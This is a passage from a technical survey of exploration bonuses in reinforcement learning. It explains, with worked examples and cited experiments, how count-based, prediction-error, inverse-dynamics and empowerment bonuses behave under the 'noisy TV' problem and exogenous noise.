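Neural networks can make similar mistakes. An untrained coin-flip network tends to output values near zero for an unfamiliar state, which would mean a very high count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. RND, by contrast, relies on its predictor generalizing imperfectly. If the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly for every possible image, the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues found no such overgeneralization when they trained predictors on images of handwritten digits.

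A bonus can also fade before the agent has used it. Bellemare and colleagues note that their density model learned much faster than the network that chose the actions. An image may therefore become familiar to the model before the agent has learned to return to it.

### When forgetting revives the bonus

Exact counts never decrease, but a learned model can forget. A simple density model shows the consequences. After each image, the model moves the probability of that image a fraction α of the way toward 1, and the probabilities of all other images the same fraction of the way toward 0. Putting this rule into the pseudo-count formula gives

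N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α

With α = 0.01, the pseudo-count is 99ρ. It can never exceed 99, even after a million visits.

In the Desk and TV example, suppose the bonus for each picture is 1/√N̂. While the agent watches the ordinary TV, each of the ten pictures has a probability of about 0.1 and a pseudo-count of about 10, so the bonus levels off near 0.32, above the Desk's task reward of 0.2. The model's probability for the Desk decays by 1% per step during this time, so the Desk's bonus grows again and the agent eventually goes back. An agent that always picks the higher sum of task reward and bonus continues to spend roughly 70% of its time at the TV indefinitely.

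Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, which introduced the PixelCNN pseudo-count. The theory called for a learning rate that shrinks over time, but a constant rate trained the network more reliably. They therefore imposed the decay by hand, multiplying the change in an image's log-probability by 0.1/√n, where n is the total number of training updates. For the same change, the bonus then shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4). Even a new image earns less as training goes on, which limits farming but also reduces the reward for discovering a new room late in training.

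A coin-flip network keeps past states and their flips in a memory of limited size, and a state's count cannot exceed the number of copies stored there. Lobel and colleagues found that when the memory was small, often-visited states dropped out of it and the network later treated them as new. For Montezuma's Revenge they stored 20 million entries and reserved 160 gigabytes of computer memory, although 5 million entries also worked well.

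### When rescaling cancels the decay

The raw error in RND varies greatly between games and during training. To keep the bonus on a consistent scale, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. This divisor shrinks as the raw bonuses shrink, so if both fall by a factor of 100, the agent receives the same bonus as before.

A running estimate of the bonuses' spread with a long memory falls more slowly than the bonuses themselves, so dividing by it gives a rescaled bonus that fades only slightly. Suppose the raw bonuses and their spread both shrink as 1/√t, and the divisor is the square root of the average squared spread over all t steps so far. That average is about (ln t)/t, so the rescaled bonus shrinks only as 1/√(ln t). Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the raw bonus falls by a factor of about 32 and the rescaled bonus by a factor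 of about 1.4.

This may have contributed to a behaviour that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once the RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept seeking danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues themselves suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes reward normalization among the features of modern training systems that affect whether optimality guarantees still hold.

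### When every observation is new

Suppose the agent in the Desk and TV example counts pictures instead of actions and gets a bonus of 1/√n the n-th time a picture appears. With the ordinary TV, the average bonus falls to 0.2 after about 250 viewings, when each of the ten pictures has appeared about 25 times. The agent gives up about 50 units of task reward, ten times as much as when it counted actions.

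The number of viewings needed grows in proportion to the number of pictures, so a TV with a million pictures would need 25 million. An Atari screen full of static has 2^235,200 possible pictures, so in practice none will ever recur and the average bonus stays at 1. The Desk gives 1.2 on the first visit but only 0.2 + 1/√2 ≈ 0.91 on the second, so after one visit the agent turns to the TV and never comes back. Only a weight β below 0.2 would eventually bring it back for good, and the designer would need to know the task rewards in advance to choose that weight.

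Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure in Montezuma's Revenge. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms to their hand-designed code, the agent watched the enemies from a distance, because their movements kept producing new codes, and neglected to enter other rooms. It scored 1,672, compared with 5,661 when the code left out enemy positions and 3,112 when random numbers replaced them. Random numbers probably did less harm because they produce new codes wherever the agent goes, so it has no incentive to stay and watch.

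RND handles a noisy TV that switches randomly among a fixed set of pictures, but it has no such protection against one that keeps showing new pictures. RND's predictor receives the picture already on the screen and is trained to reproduce the target network's output for it, so it doesn't need to predict which picture comes next. With ten pictures, the predictor has ten outputs to learn. Its error on each can fall toward zero, and the bonus falls with it, even though the order of the pictures stays random.

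On the TV that never repeats, each picture is a new input, and the predictor has not trained on its answer. The error falls only as far as the predictor can generalize from earlier pictures. It may fall considerably if the pictures have a lot in common, but it is not guaranteed to fall below the Desk's advantage. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) ran tests with a random display, and RND was among the methods whose success rates dropped to nearly zero.

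### Bonuses that start again every episode

Yuan treats the vanishing bonus as a weakness of both counts and prediction errors. *Never Give Up* (2020) explains that once the bonus is gone, the agent returns to undirected exploration, even if it has not yet found the best policy. An episodic bonus avoids this by comparing each state only with earlier states in the same episode, so every state counts as new again when the next episode starts.

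The simplest version, which *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to Stanton and Clune, gives a bonus of 1 for a state the agent has not yet visited in the episode and 0 otherwise. Never Give Up stores a compressed description of each state and gives a larger bonus the further the current state is from its nearest stored neighbours. It multiplies this bonus by an RND-based factor that favours states that are also new over the agent's lifetime. The episodic bonus remains after this factor has faded.

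E3B (exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses) replaces the distance to neighbours with an inverse count over features. The calculation resembles the one in the key-and-door example, except that the counts cover only the current episode.

Joseph and colleagues point out that a purely episodic bonus does not distinguish between a region the agent has long known and one it knows nothing about, if both are new in the current episode. Combining novelty within an episode with novelty over all of training can help. Never Give Up, which combines the two, gave the best results on image-based tasks that require several skills together in a comparison by Keller and colleagues, which trained a separate policy for the task.

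Without a separate task policy, an episodic bonus permanently reduces the task reward the agent collects. Suppose the Desk and TV task restarts every 100 steps, and each picture gives a bonus of 1 the first time it appears in an episode. Watching is worthwhile while the chance of a new picture exceeds 0.2, so the agent watches until it has seen eight of the ten pictures. That takes about 14 viewings on average, and the agent loses about 2.9 of the 20 units of task reward available. This loss recurs in every episode, however long the agent trains. If the TV never repeats a picture, the agent spends almost all of every episode watching it.

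## Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy-TV trap

RND's predictor only has to reproduce an output for the picture already on the screen. In prediction-error curiosity, the agent's model has the harder task of predicting the next observation, and the bonus is the size of its error. This bonus leads the agent to look for places where it cannot yet predict what its actions will do. But if the next observation is random, the error and the bonus never go away.

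### From Schmidhuber's controllers to deep learning

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed this kind of curiosity for a system with two parts. A world model predicts the next input from the current input and action, and a controller chooses the actions. The controller receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its errors shrink and so does the reward. The controller then moves on to less predictable parts of the environment, behavior that Schmidhuber called "boredom".

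In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that a controller rewarded for its model's prediction error will, in a partly random environment, concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. Such a controller also has no reason to learn easy things before things that are predictable but hard to learn. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he wrote that the original version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. His remedy was to reward the improvement instead of the error.

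Researchers nevertheless returned to prediction error with deep learning. The best-known version is ICM (2017), which predicts learned features of the next image instead of its pixels. Burda and colleagues tested the approach in 54 environments, with prediction error as the only reward. Agents using ICM's type of features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using the features of a fixed random network. Errors measured in raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

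These results partly reflect how people design games. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the player hits more of them, so hitting bricks raises both the agent's bonus and its score. Losing all its lives returns the agent to a familiar starting screen, so it learns to stay alive. Most Atari 2600 games are also deterministic, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). This probably helps explain why Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in any game and had to build an environment to demonstrate it.

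### Why training cannot remove the whole error

Let x be the next observation, p the model's prediction, and m the average of x over everything that could happen next. For a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel,

expected (x − p)² = (m − p)² + expected (x − m)²

This follows from writing x − p as (x − m) + (m − p) and squaring it. The cross term 2(x − m)(m − p) averages to zero because x − m does. For a whole image, the equation holds for each pixel, and summing over pixels gives the total.

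The term (m − p)² is the model's own error. Training removes it by moving p toward m, if the model is capable enough. The other term, the variance of the outcome, does not contain p, so training cannot change it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) show in *Curiosity-Critic* that rewarding the raw error amounts to assuming that this variance is zero, which is true only in a deterministic environment.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) further divides the model's own error into bias, a systematic error that can come from the model's limits, and error that depends on which data the model happened to train on. Only the second part shows where more data would help, but the agent observes just the total.

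A different measure of error does not solve the problem. A model can assign a probability to each possible observation, and the bonus can be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even with unlimited experience, this bonus falls only to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness.

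### Ten pictures, forever

In the Desk and TV example, the ordinary TV shows one of ten equally likely pictures. Represent each picture as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that picture's position and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot vector). The best prediction is the average of the ten lists, which has 0.1 in every position. Whichever picture appears, the squared error is

(1 − 0.1)² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9

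A model that always predicts the same picture does worse. Its error is 0 a tenth of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.8.

The Desk always looks the same, so its error falls to zero and only its task reward of 0.2 remains. With β = 1, the TV's 0.9 exceeds this at every step. Over a million steps at the TV, the agent gives up 200,000 units of task reward. With a count-based bonus of 1/√n for each action, it gave up 5 units.

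Very little of this bonus reflects anything the agent could learn. If the model predicts the average of the n pictures it has seen, its expected error is 0.9 + 0.9/n. More data can reduce only the 0.9/n term, which is 0.009 after 100 viewings, or about 1% of the bonus.

With k equally likely pictures, the unavoidable error is 1 − 1/k. Burda and colleagues mention in their RND paper that a coin flip would also attract such an agent. A coin has k = 2, so the error is 0.5, still more than the Desk's 0.2.

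### Why a smaller β is no general cure

The trap disappears when 0.9β < 0.2, or β < 2/9 (about 0.22). To find this threshold, the designer must know both how much task reward is at stake and how noisy the TV is.

The safe value of β also depends on how the program represents the observation. Suppose the TV shows static on an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale screen, with each pixel's value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each pixel has a variance of 1/12, so the unavoidable squared error, summed over all pixels, is 7,056/12 = 588, and β must be below about 0.0003. At that weight, a useful discovery that raises the error by 1 adds only 0.0003 to the reward.

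If the task reward is far away, β must be even smaller. Suppose a goal 100 steps from the ten-picture TV gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.37 to an agent at the TV, while watching forever is worth 0.9β/(1 − γ) = 90β. The agent leaves for the goal only if β is below about 0.004.

Even then, the agent must first find the goal. Until it does, its task reward is always zero, so its combined reward is β times the bonus. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the TV is just as attractive with β = 0.0001 as with β = 1, apart from any random exploration that the training algorithm adds. A small β can get the agent to leave the TV once it has found the goal, but it does not help the agent find the goal.

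### Which kinds of noise trap an agent

Noise traps an agent if the agent can get more of it by behaving differently. If the amount of noise is the same whatever the agent does, it acts as a constant bonus, which does not change the best policy in a task that never ends.

Static that is always on the screen adds a roughly constant bonus, but it can still hide useful signals. If static fills a quarter of the 84-by-84 screen, it adds about 147 to the squared pixel error at every step, typically varying by about 3 between steps. A discovery that adds 1 to the error is easy to miss amid that variation. The agent would need to average over about 40 visits to reduce the typical fluctuation to 0.5, and by then the discovery may no longer be new. If reaching the goal ends the episode, constant static can also trap the agent, because any constant bonus then rewards delay.

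A television in one room is a trap because the agent can stay in that room. A randomly moving object, which Jarrett and colleagues give as an example of state-dependent noise, is also a trap. Noise that the agent switches on with an action is even easier to exploit. If a remote control works everywhere, the agent can start collecting the bonus before it has explored anything.

Randomness in the agent's own movements is a less obvious case. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable with "sticky actions", where at each step the game has a fixed probability ς of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the two actions would lead to observations a distance d apart, the unavoidable squared error is ς(1 − ς)d², or about 0.19d² when ς = 0.25. The error is zero when the agent repeats its last action or when both actions have the same result, and it is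 largest when the agent switches between actions with very different results.

Sticky actions affect the whole game, but the agent can still use them to collect more bonus by changing direction where a repeated action would matter most. In Q\*bert, for example, a repeated action can send the character off the edge of a pyramid, so a prediction-error bonus may reward last-moment changes of direction near the edge. Jarrett and colleagues found that a noise-robust version of a leading curiosity method explored better than the original in difficult Atari games with sticky actions.

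A sequence that isn't random can also trap an agent. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few digits does no better than guessing. If the TV showed its ten pictures in the order of these digits, such a learner would still have an error of about 0.9 per viewing. A better model would remove this trap, though not one caused by true noise. For a model with limited capacity and training time, the two have the same effect. Bhaskara and Wang therefore count any error that the model cannot reduce in practice as part of the unavoidable error.

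### The television experiments

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by adding a television to their maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM-style features and random ones, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. They show the delay only in learning curves and don't quantify it.

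*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes this result more strongly, saying that the agent learned to switch channels forever. The milder account fits the calculation with the distant goal, because once an agent has reached the goal often enough to learn its value, going there may be worth more than watching television.

Savinov and colleagues ran a larger test of their own in simulated three-dimensional mazes. Each two-minute episode took place in a new maze, and the agent received 10 points every time it reached the goal. In the harder version, it never started in the same room as the goal. A television covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some tests, the television showed an animal picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30, and a special action replaced it with a random one from the set. In others, it showed static, which changed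 either at every step or only when the agent used the special action.

The table gives the average score over 30 training runs in the harder maze. "Prediction error" is ICM. "Reachability" is Savinov and colleagues' bonus, which rewards observations that appear to be more than a few steps from anything the agent remembers from the episode. Changing the channel takes only one step, so it should earn little. The "map" bonus uses the agent's true coordinates to reward it for the number of different places it visits.

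| Television | No bonus | Prediction error | Reachability | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 54.3 |
| 3 pictures, changed by an action | 6.5 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| 10 pictures, changed by an action | 8.3 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 35.9 |
| 30 pictures, changed by an action | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 36.3 |
| Static, changing at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 35.5 |
| Static, changed by an action | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 35.4 |

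The prediction-error agent scored higher than the agent with no bonus when there was no television, but this lead is uncertain because each result has a spread of about 4 points. It scored lower than the no-bonus agent with every kind of television, although the difference in the last row is too small to mean much. A television with three pictures lowered its score at least as much as one with thirty.

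The bonus does not account for the whole drop. The agent with the map bonus, which ignores what is on the screen, also lost about a third of its score. In an easier version of the maze, the agent with no bonus fell from 27.0 points to between 8.5 and 11.6. A television that hides or clutters part of the view evidently makes the task harder. The scores also do not support the expectation, based on the distinction between trapping and drowning, that static under the agent's control is worse than static that never stops.

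The same work contains clearer evidence of bonus farming in mazes with no television. The simulator's standard actions include firing a weapon, and the ICM agent learned to shoot until it ran out of ammunition because each shot produced images that were hard to predict. In a test with no task reward, it scored 72 for area covered, compared with 191 for an agent with no reward of any kind and 475 for the reachability agent. The ICM agent's coverage rose at first and then declined.

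Savinov and colleagues then removed the firing action, but the ICM agent still covered less than half as much as the agent with no reward (87 against 217). Based on videos, they suspect that it stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. The walls aren't random, so these changes seem to be regular but too complex for the model to predict. The mazes in this test also had a new layout and new textures in every episode. In a fixed maze from an earlier benchmark, which eventually becomes predictable, ICM reached the goal in every version of the task.

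Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a simpler test without an agent. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was followed by the same image again and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The network's error stayed much higher on the random pairs, so any agent rewarded for this error would have preferred them. The team also tested agents in a grid of four or six rooms. Agents with a prediction-error bonus visited more of the grid than agents without one, but they made little progress when the team added a television that responded to an action.

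### Agents that avoid surprise

Surprise minimisation reverses the sign of the bonus, so the agent receives a penalty equal to its prediction error. This removes the attraction to noise, but an agent with no other reward can then stare at a blank wall forever. Its prediction error there soon falls to zero, and no other observation can produce a lower penalty.

A task reward may not be enough to make the agent leave the Desk. If the rewards in the example are swapped, so that TV gives 0.2 and Desk gives 0, then with β = 1 the TV is worth 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 per step. The Desk is worth 0 once the model has learned what it looks like, so the agent stays there and gives up 0.2 at every step. The agent does the task only if β is below 2/9, the same threshold as before.

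Surprise minimisation also discourages exploration when the agent needs it most, because it penalises anything unfamiliar until the model has learned to predict it. It may suit tasks such as keeping an unstable machine steady, where surprises usually mean something has gone wrong. In a game, however, it can reward failure. The curious agents of Burda and colleagues avoided dying because death sent them back to a familiar start, so an agent that seeks predictability would have a reason to die on purpose.

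A useful bonus therefore has to be low for both blank walls and static. Schmidhuber compares this to an infant, who gets bored with things it already understands and with things it does not understand at all. Mavor-Parker and colleagues mention another option, which is to reward a strong dependence of future observations on the present state and action. A blank wall that looks the same whatever the agent does lacks this dependence, as does static that changes independently of everything else.

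## Ignoring what the agent cannot control

A prediction-error bonus is vulnerable to static because the agent's model tries to predict the whole observation. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so the pixel error stays high even though the leaves don't affect the agent.

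"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" divides the causes of change in an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things that do neither (such as leaves moving in the wind). It proposes measuring surprise only in features that cover the first two groups, so that the agent ignores the third.

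### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ICM, learns such features from the agent's own experience. It has three parts:

- An encoder turns each observation x into a list of features φ(x).
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.

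The bonus is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

bonus = (η/2) ‖predicted φ(x′) − actual φ(x′)‖²

Training the inverse model pushes the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the action. Leaves move the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so encoding them does not help.

In the Desk and TV example, the encoder needs only one feature, 0 for the desk and 1 for any picture. The forward model can predict this feature perfectly from the action. The TV's bonus then falls to zero even if the TV never repeats a picture, so the Desk's task reward of 0.2 determines the agent's choice.

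The encoder may merge the pictures, but this isn't certain because the inverse model's training objective doesn't favor either merging them or keeping them apart. If the encoder gives each picture a different code, the inverse model can identify the action just as well, but the forward model is left with an unpredictable target.

The training also does not ensure that the features cover the second group. An approaching car usually moves in the same way whatever the agent does, so its motion does not help predict the action, and the encoder can leave the car out.

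### Why a remote control defeats it

Suppose the TV holds its picture until the agent presses a button, which brings up one of the ten pictures at random. The inverse model can detect a press only from a change in the picture. If the encoder gave pictures 3 and 7 the same features, the model couldn't distinguish a press that replaced 3 with 7 from no press. Accurate predictions therefore require different features for all ten pictures.

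The forward model now has to predict the next picture, which is impossible. If each picture has its own feature, the squared error is 0.9 per press, as it was for the raw pictures. A better inverse model makes the problem worse because it distinguishes the pictures more reliably. This would explain why the channel-changing action in Burda and colleagues' experiments slowed agents with ICM-style features.

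Despite later methods, learning a feature space in which surprise is robust to noise is still an open problem, according to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026).

### A model of exogenous noise

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, made the idea precise with a model called the exogenous block Markov decision process. The hidden state of the environment has two parts, a controllable part s and an exogenous part ξ. They change independently:

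P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(ξ′ | ξ)

The action a appears only in the first factor. For an agent walking beside a pond, s is its position on the path, and ξ covers the ducks, the ripples and the light. The agent sees only an image that depends on both. The word "block" refers to the assumption that no image can come from two different hidden states, so s can in principle be recovered from the image.

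Recovering s can make a task much smaller. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that sees nine mazes at once but controls a figure in only one. With 68 positions per maze, there are about 31 quadrillion possible arrangements, but only 68 controllable states.

An agent that knows s can also count visits to s instead of images. A TV that never repeats a picture then counts as a single state, so a bonus of 1/√n shrinks as the agent keeps watching, just as it would in a small task.

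### How one-step prediction merges different places

ICM's inverse model looks only one step ahead, which is not enough to recover s. A small example, adapted from Lamb and colleagues, shows why. Six rooms form a ring, and the agent can go forward, go back or stay. Suppose the encoder gives opposite rooms the same label:

| Rooms | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A |
| 2 and 5 | B |
| 3 and 6 | C |

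Going forward changes A to B, B to C and C to A. Going back reverses this, and staying keeps the label. Two successive labels therefore reveal the action, so the inverse model makes no errors. The forward model makes none either, so ICM's bonus can be zero in rooms that the agent has never entered. Efroni and colleagues prove that, in general, a one-step inverse model may merge any two states that the agent cannot reach in one step from the same place.

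Looking two steps ahead separates the rooms. From room 2, the agent can reach room 4 in two steps only by going forward first, and room 1 only by first going back or staying. A model that predicts the first action from observations two steps apart therefore does better if the encoder represents rooms 1 and 4 differently. The same argument works for the other pairs.

This example needs the option to stay, which the original example lacks. Without it, the agent alternates between odd and even rooms whatever it does. Opposite rooms then differ only in a way that depends on time and not on the agent's actions, so merging them loses nothing the agent controls.

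### Predicting from further away

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts whole sequences of actions. For each step of an H-step episode, PPE extends the sequences it has kept by every possible action, runs them in random order, and trains a classifier to guess from the final observation which sequence led there. The ducks don't help the classifier, because they behave the same way after every sequence. If two sequences lead to the same controllable state, the classifier cannot distinguish them, and PPE drops one.

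With high probability, PPE finds a set of sequences that reaches every reachable controllable state. With S controllable states and A actions, the number of episodes it needs grows as S²A²H, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of exogenous states.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock" with ten actions per step, in which one wrong action ruins the episode and the observation includes random bits. They gave each method up to 500,000 episodes to earn half the best possible reward. PPE succeeded at every lock length. An agent with an RND bonus succeeded with locks of 5 and 10 steps but not with 20 or 40, and a method based on one-step inverse dynamics failed at every length.

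Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, is easier to combine with ordinary deep learning. It predicts only the first action taken between one observation and another k steps later, for many values of k. Unlike ICM, it also pushes the encoder to discard noise, by limiting how much information the encoder can pass on. In theory, the method picks the encoder with the fewest states among those that predict the action best.

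Researchers tested AC-State on a robot arm that moved among nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking past. After six hours of random movements, they measured how well each method's features revealed the arm's true position. AC-State scored 99.83%, a one-step inverse model 86.75%, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the image, 20.82%. Both inverse models ignored the television, but the one-step model merged three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts.

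AC-State also helped in the nine-maze task when Lamb and colleagues added actions that sent the agent back to its starting point. The agent counted visits to its learned states and headed for rarely visited ones. It reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps, while an agent taking random actions reached no more than a quarter of them.

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) corrected two errors in the original analysis of AC-State. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that looking D steps ahead was enough, where D is the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one controllable state to another. Some environments require on the order of D² steps, and 2D² + D is always enough unless the environment is periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only at fixed intervals.

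In a periodic environment, increasing the number of steps may never be enough. In one of Levine and colleagues' examples, an agent at a junction chooses between two loops, each of which passes through two rooms and returns to the junction. Its actions have no effect anywhere else. A model can infer the choice at the junction just from which loop the agent is in, so the encoder can merge the two rooms of a loop. The agent then cannot tell when it will be back at the junction.

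Their remedy, ACDF, adds a forward model that must predict the next learned state. The agent sometimes stays in the loop and sometimes returns to the junction from the merged rooms, so the forward model makes errors until the encoder separates them. In a periodic task with image observations, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in 1 of 20. Levine and colleagues describe such failures as edge cases, since AC-State should work if the agent can stay put in at least one state.

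### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees require the controllable part to be small and nearly deterministic. PPE allows the probabilities of the next controllable state to differ from those of a deterministic system by a total of at most 1/(4SH). For ten states (S) and twenty steps (H), the limit is 1/800. Sticky actions that repeat the previous move a quarter of the time can produce a difference of 0.5.

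The random remote control violates the model's assumptions more severely. Because the picture now depends on the agent's actions, it belongs to s, not ξ, and the difference from a deterministic system is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The theory therefore offers no protection against this television, which also defeats ICM.

A television that the agent can only switch on and off is easier to handle, because the broadcast continues whether or not the agent watches. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) covers this case by allowing part of the noise to be hidden from view. Its algorithm, STEEL, also needs no restarts. It repeats a sequence of actions until the agent cycles through the same controllable states, then keeps going long enough for the noise to change between samples. The paper bounds the number of steps STEEL needs, whereas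 the proofs for AC-State and ACDF only cover unlimited data. But STEEL requires deterministic transitions in s and an upper bound on how long the noise takes to become nearly independent of its past.

The requirement of a small s excludes many practical tasks. Lamb and colleagues mention arms with many joints and robots that handle several objects, where the number of combinations grows very large. Their proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage, and that noise does not influence the agent's choice of actions while it collects data.

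Researchers have relaxed the assumption of determinism but have added other requirements. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows random transitions if the agent's set of candidate value functions satisfies a demanding condition called completeness. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses a simulator that can return to earlier states. More recent work, such as *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025), still assumes that the controllable dynamics are deterministic.

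### When uncontrollable things matter

An agent may need to know about things it cannot control. A shop cannot set customer demand, but it has to consider demand when ordering stock. The task policy may therefore still need to observe noise that a designer removes from the exploration bonus. If the task reward depends on ξ, the designer can still use PPE's action sequences for exploration and train the final policy on full observations.

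*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2026) shows that in some of these tasks the agent needs no exploration bonus. The paper assumes that the agent knows its reward function and how its actions change the controllable part, and has to learn only how the exogenous part behaves. Suppose a shop has 5 items, orders 3 more and then sells 6, leaving 2. If the shop knows that demand was 6, it can calculate that ordering 10 would have left 9. It can therefore use each day's demand to work out how every possible order would have turned out, whichever order it placed.

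For tasks with finitely many states, Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the action it currently rates best has regret of order H²|Ξ|√K over K episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |Ξ| is the number of exogenous states. If the reward function or the effect of actions is also unknown, regret can grow in proportion to K, so the agent has to explore. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) also separates the two parts explicitly, and its algorithms learned from fewer samples than standard ones in toy tasks and one real-world domain.

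*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) learns features from time instead of actions. It trains a network to match each later state to the earlier state and action it followed, and rewards the agent where this is difficult. In its noisy-TV test, adding noise did not change performance. The noise was new at every step, so it could not help the network match states. Noise that persists is harder to handle. Efroni and colleagues show that an earlier method, which learned to tell real transitions from fake ones, used the ducks' positions to do so and therefore kept them in its features.

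### Rewarding control itself

Empowerment takes the idea a step further and rewards the agent for having control. Keller and colleagues define it as the channel capacity from actions to future states:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the later state S′. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing A. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

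The agent gets no bonus for ambient noise, because knowing its action does not help to predict the noise. A button that brings up one of ten random pictures gives a bonus of about 0.76 bits, which comes from the choice between keeping the picture and changing it. Adding more pictures can raise the bonus to at most 1 bit.

Empowerment gives a larger bonus when the agent has a reliable remote control. Suppose that at the Desk the agent can stay or go to the TV, and at the TV it can press one of seven buttons, each with its own fixed picture, or go back. The agent can produce eight results at the TV, which is 3 bits of empowerment, and two at the Desk, which is 1 bit. With β = 1, it earns 3 per step at the TV and 1.2 at the Desk, so it stays at the TV. ICM's bonus would fade as its forward model learned what each button does, but empowerment stays the same however well the agent knows the buttons.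 The Desk is the better place to stay only if β is below 0.1.

The same thing can happen without a screen. Lamb and colleagues point out that in a maze with two rooms, empowerment is highest in the doorway, because the agent can easily reach both rooms from there. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to stand in the doorway instead of exploring either room. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* notes that exploring what the agent can control may improve its model as a side effect, but is not the same as trying to improve the model.

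Empowerment is also hard to calculate. Mohamed and colleagues call the full objective intractable, so practical methods use approximations. Keller and colleagues found that many methods in this family beat random exploration when the agent could sense its own joints directly, but gave no benefit in a game it saw only as images. They suspect that estimates of mutual information become unreliable for such large observations.

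## Subtracting unpredictable noise and rewarding learning progress

A designer can also keep prediction error as the basis of the bonus and subtract the part that no amount of learning would remove:

bonus = current error − error that would remain after learning

The difference stays positive for something learnable until the model has learned it, but soon shrinks to zero for a coin flip because the model quickly learns all it can.

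### Why the difference measures progress

Bhaskara and Wang derive this formula from the broader goal of rewarding every reduction in the model's error on everything the agent has seen. Calculating that reward directly would require testing the model on the agent's whole history after each update, but the sum simplifies. Suppose the model's error on some transition is 5 when the agent first makes it, and later updates reduce the error to 3 and then to 2, where it stays. The improvements of 2 and 1 add up to 5 − 2. The intermediate errors always cancel, so each visit contributes the model's error at the time of the visit minus its error on the same transition at the end of training. The cancellation is exact only without discounting.

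The final error is unknown during training, so each method needs a substitute for it.

| Method | Starts from | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error curiosity | Current error | Nothing |
| One-step improvement | Error before an update | Error on the same observation after the update |
| Aleatoric mapping | Current error | Predicted variance |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | Current error, given a summary of the randomness | Nothing |
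| Learning Progress Monitoring | Predicted error of the previous model | Error of the current model |
| Curiosity-Critic | Current error | Predicted error after an update |

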